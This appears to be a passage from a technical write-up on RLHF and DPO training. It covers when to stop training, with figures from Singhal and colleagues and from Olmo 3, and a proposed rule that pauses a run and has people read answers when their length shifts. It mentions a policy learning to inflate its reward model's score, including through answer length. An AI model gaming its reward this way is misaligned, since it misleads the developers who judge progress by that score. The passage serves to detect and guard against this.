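Training for longer often brings little improvement. Singhal and colleagues usually ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps, and runs of up to 400 steps generally didn't improve the reward or the win rate. For DPO, the amount of data plays a similar role to the number of steps. In *Olmo 3*, scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a mathematics benchmark were still improving when the other two began to fall.

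The reward model's score shouldn't be used to decide when to stop training, because the policy has learned to raise it. *Olmo 3* instead trained models with several limits on length difference, kept the best checkpoint for each limit, and chose among them by plotting performance against length and reading the answers. When checkpoints from the later reinforcement learning had equal average scores, it gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help.

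A developer can turn this into a simple rule before training starts. Training ends when correctness and win rates at matched length have stopped improving for several checkpoints in a row, and the developer keeps the earliest checkpoint on that plateau. If mean length changes by more than 20% for any prompt type, the run should also pause until someone has read about 50 of the affected answers. The 20% threshold is a judgment call, but it would have paused training for all three balanced policies in the first table, two of them because their answers had become much shorter. If the added text is useful, or the missing text was padding, training can continue. Otherwise, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint and correct the reward model, because more training on the same reward will usually make the problem worse.
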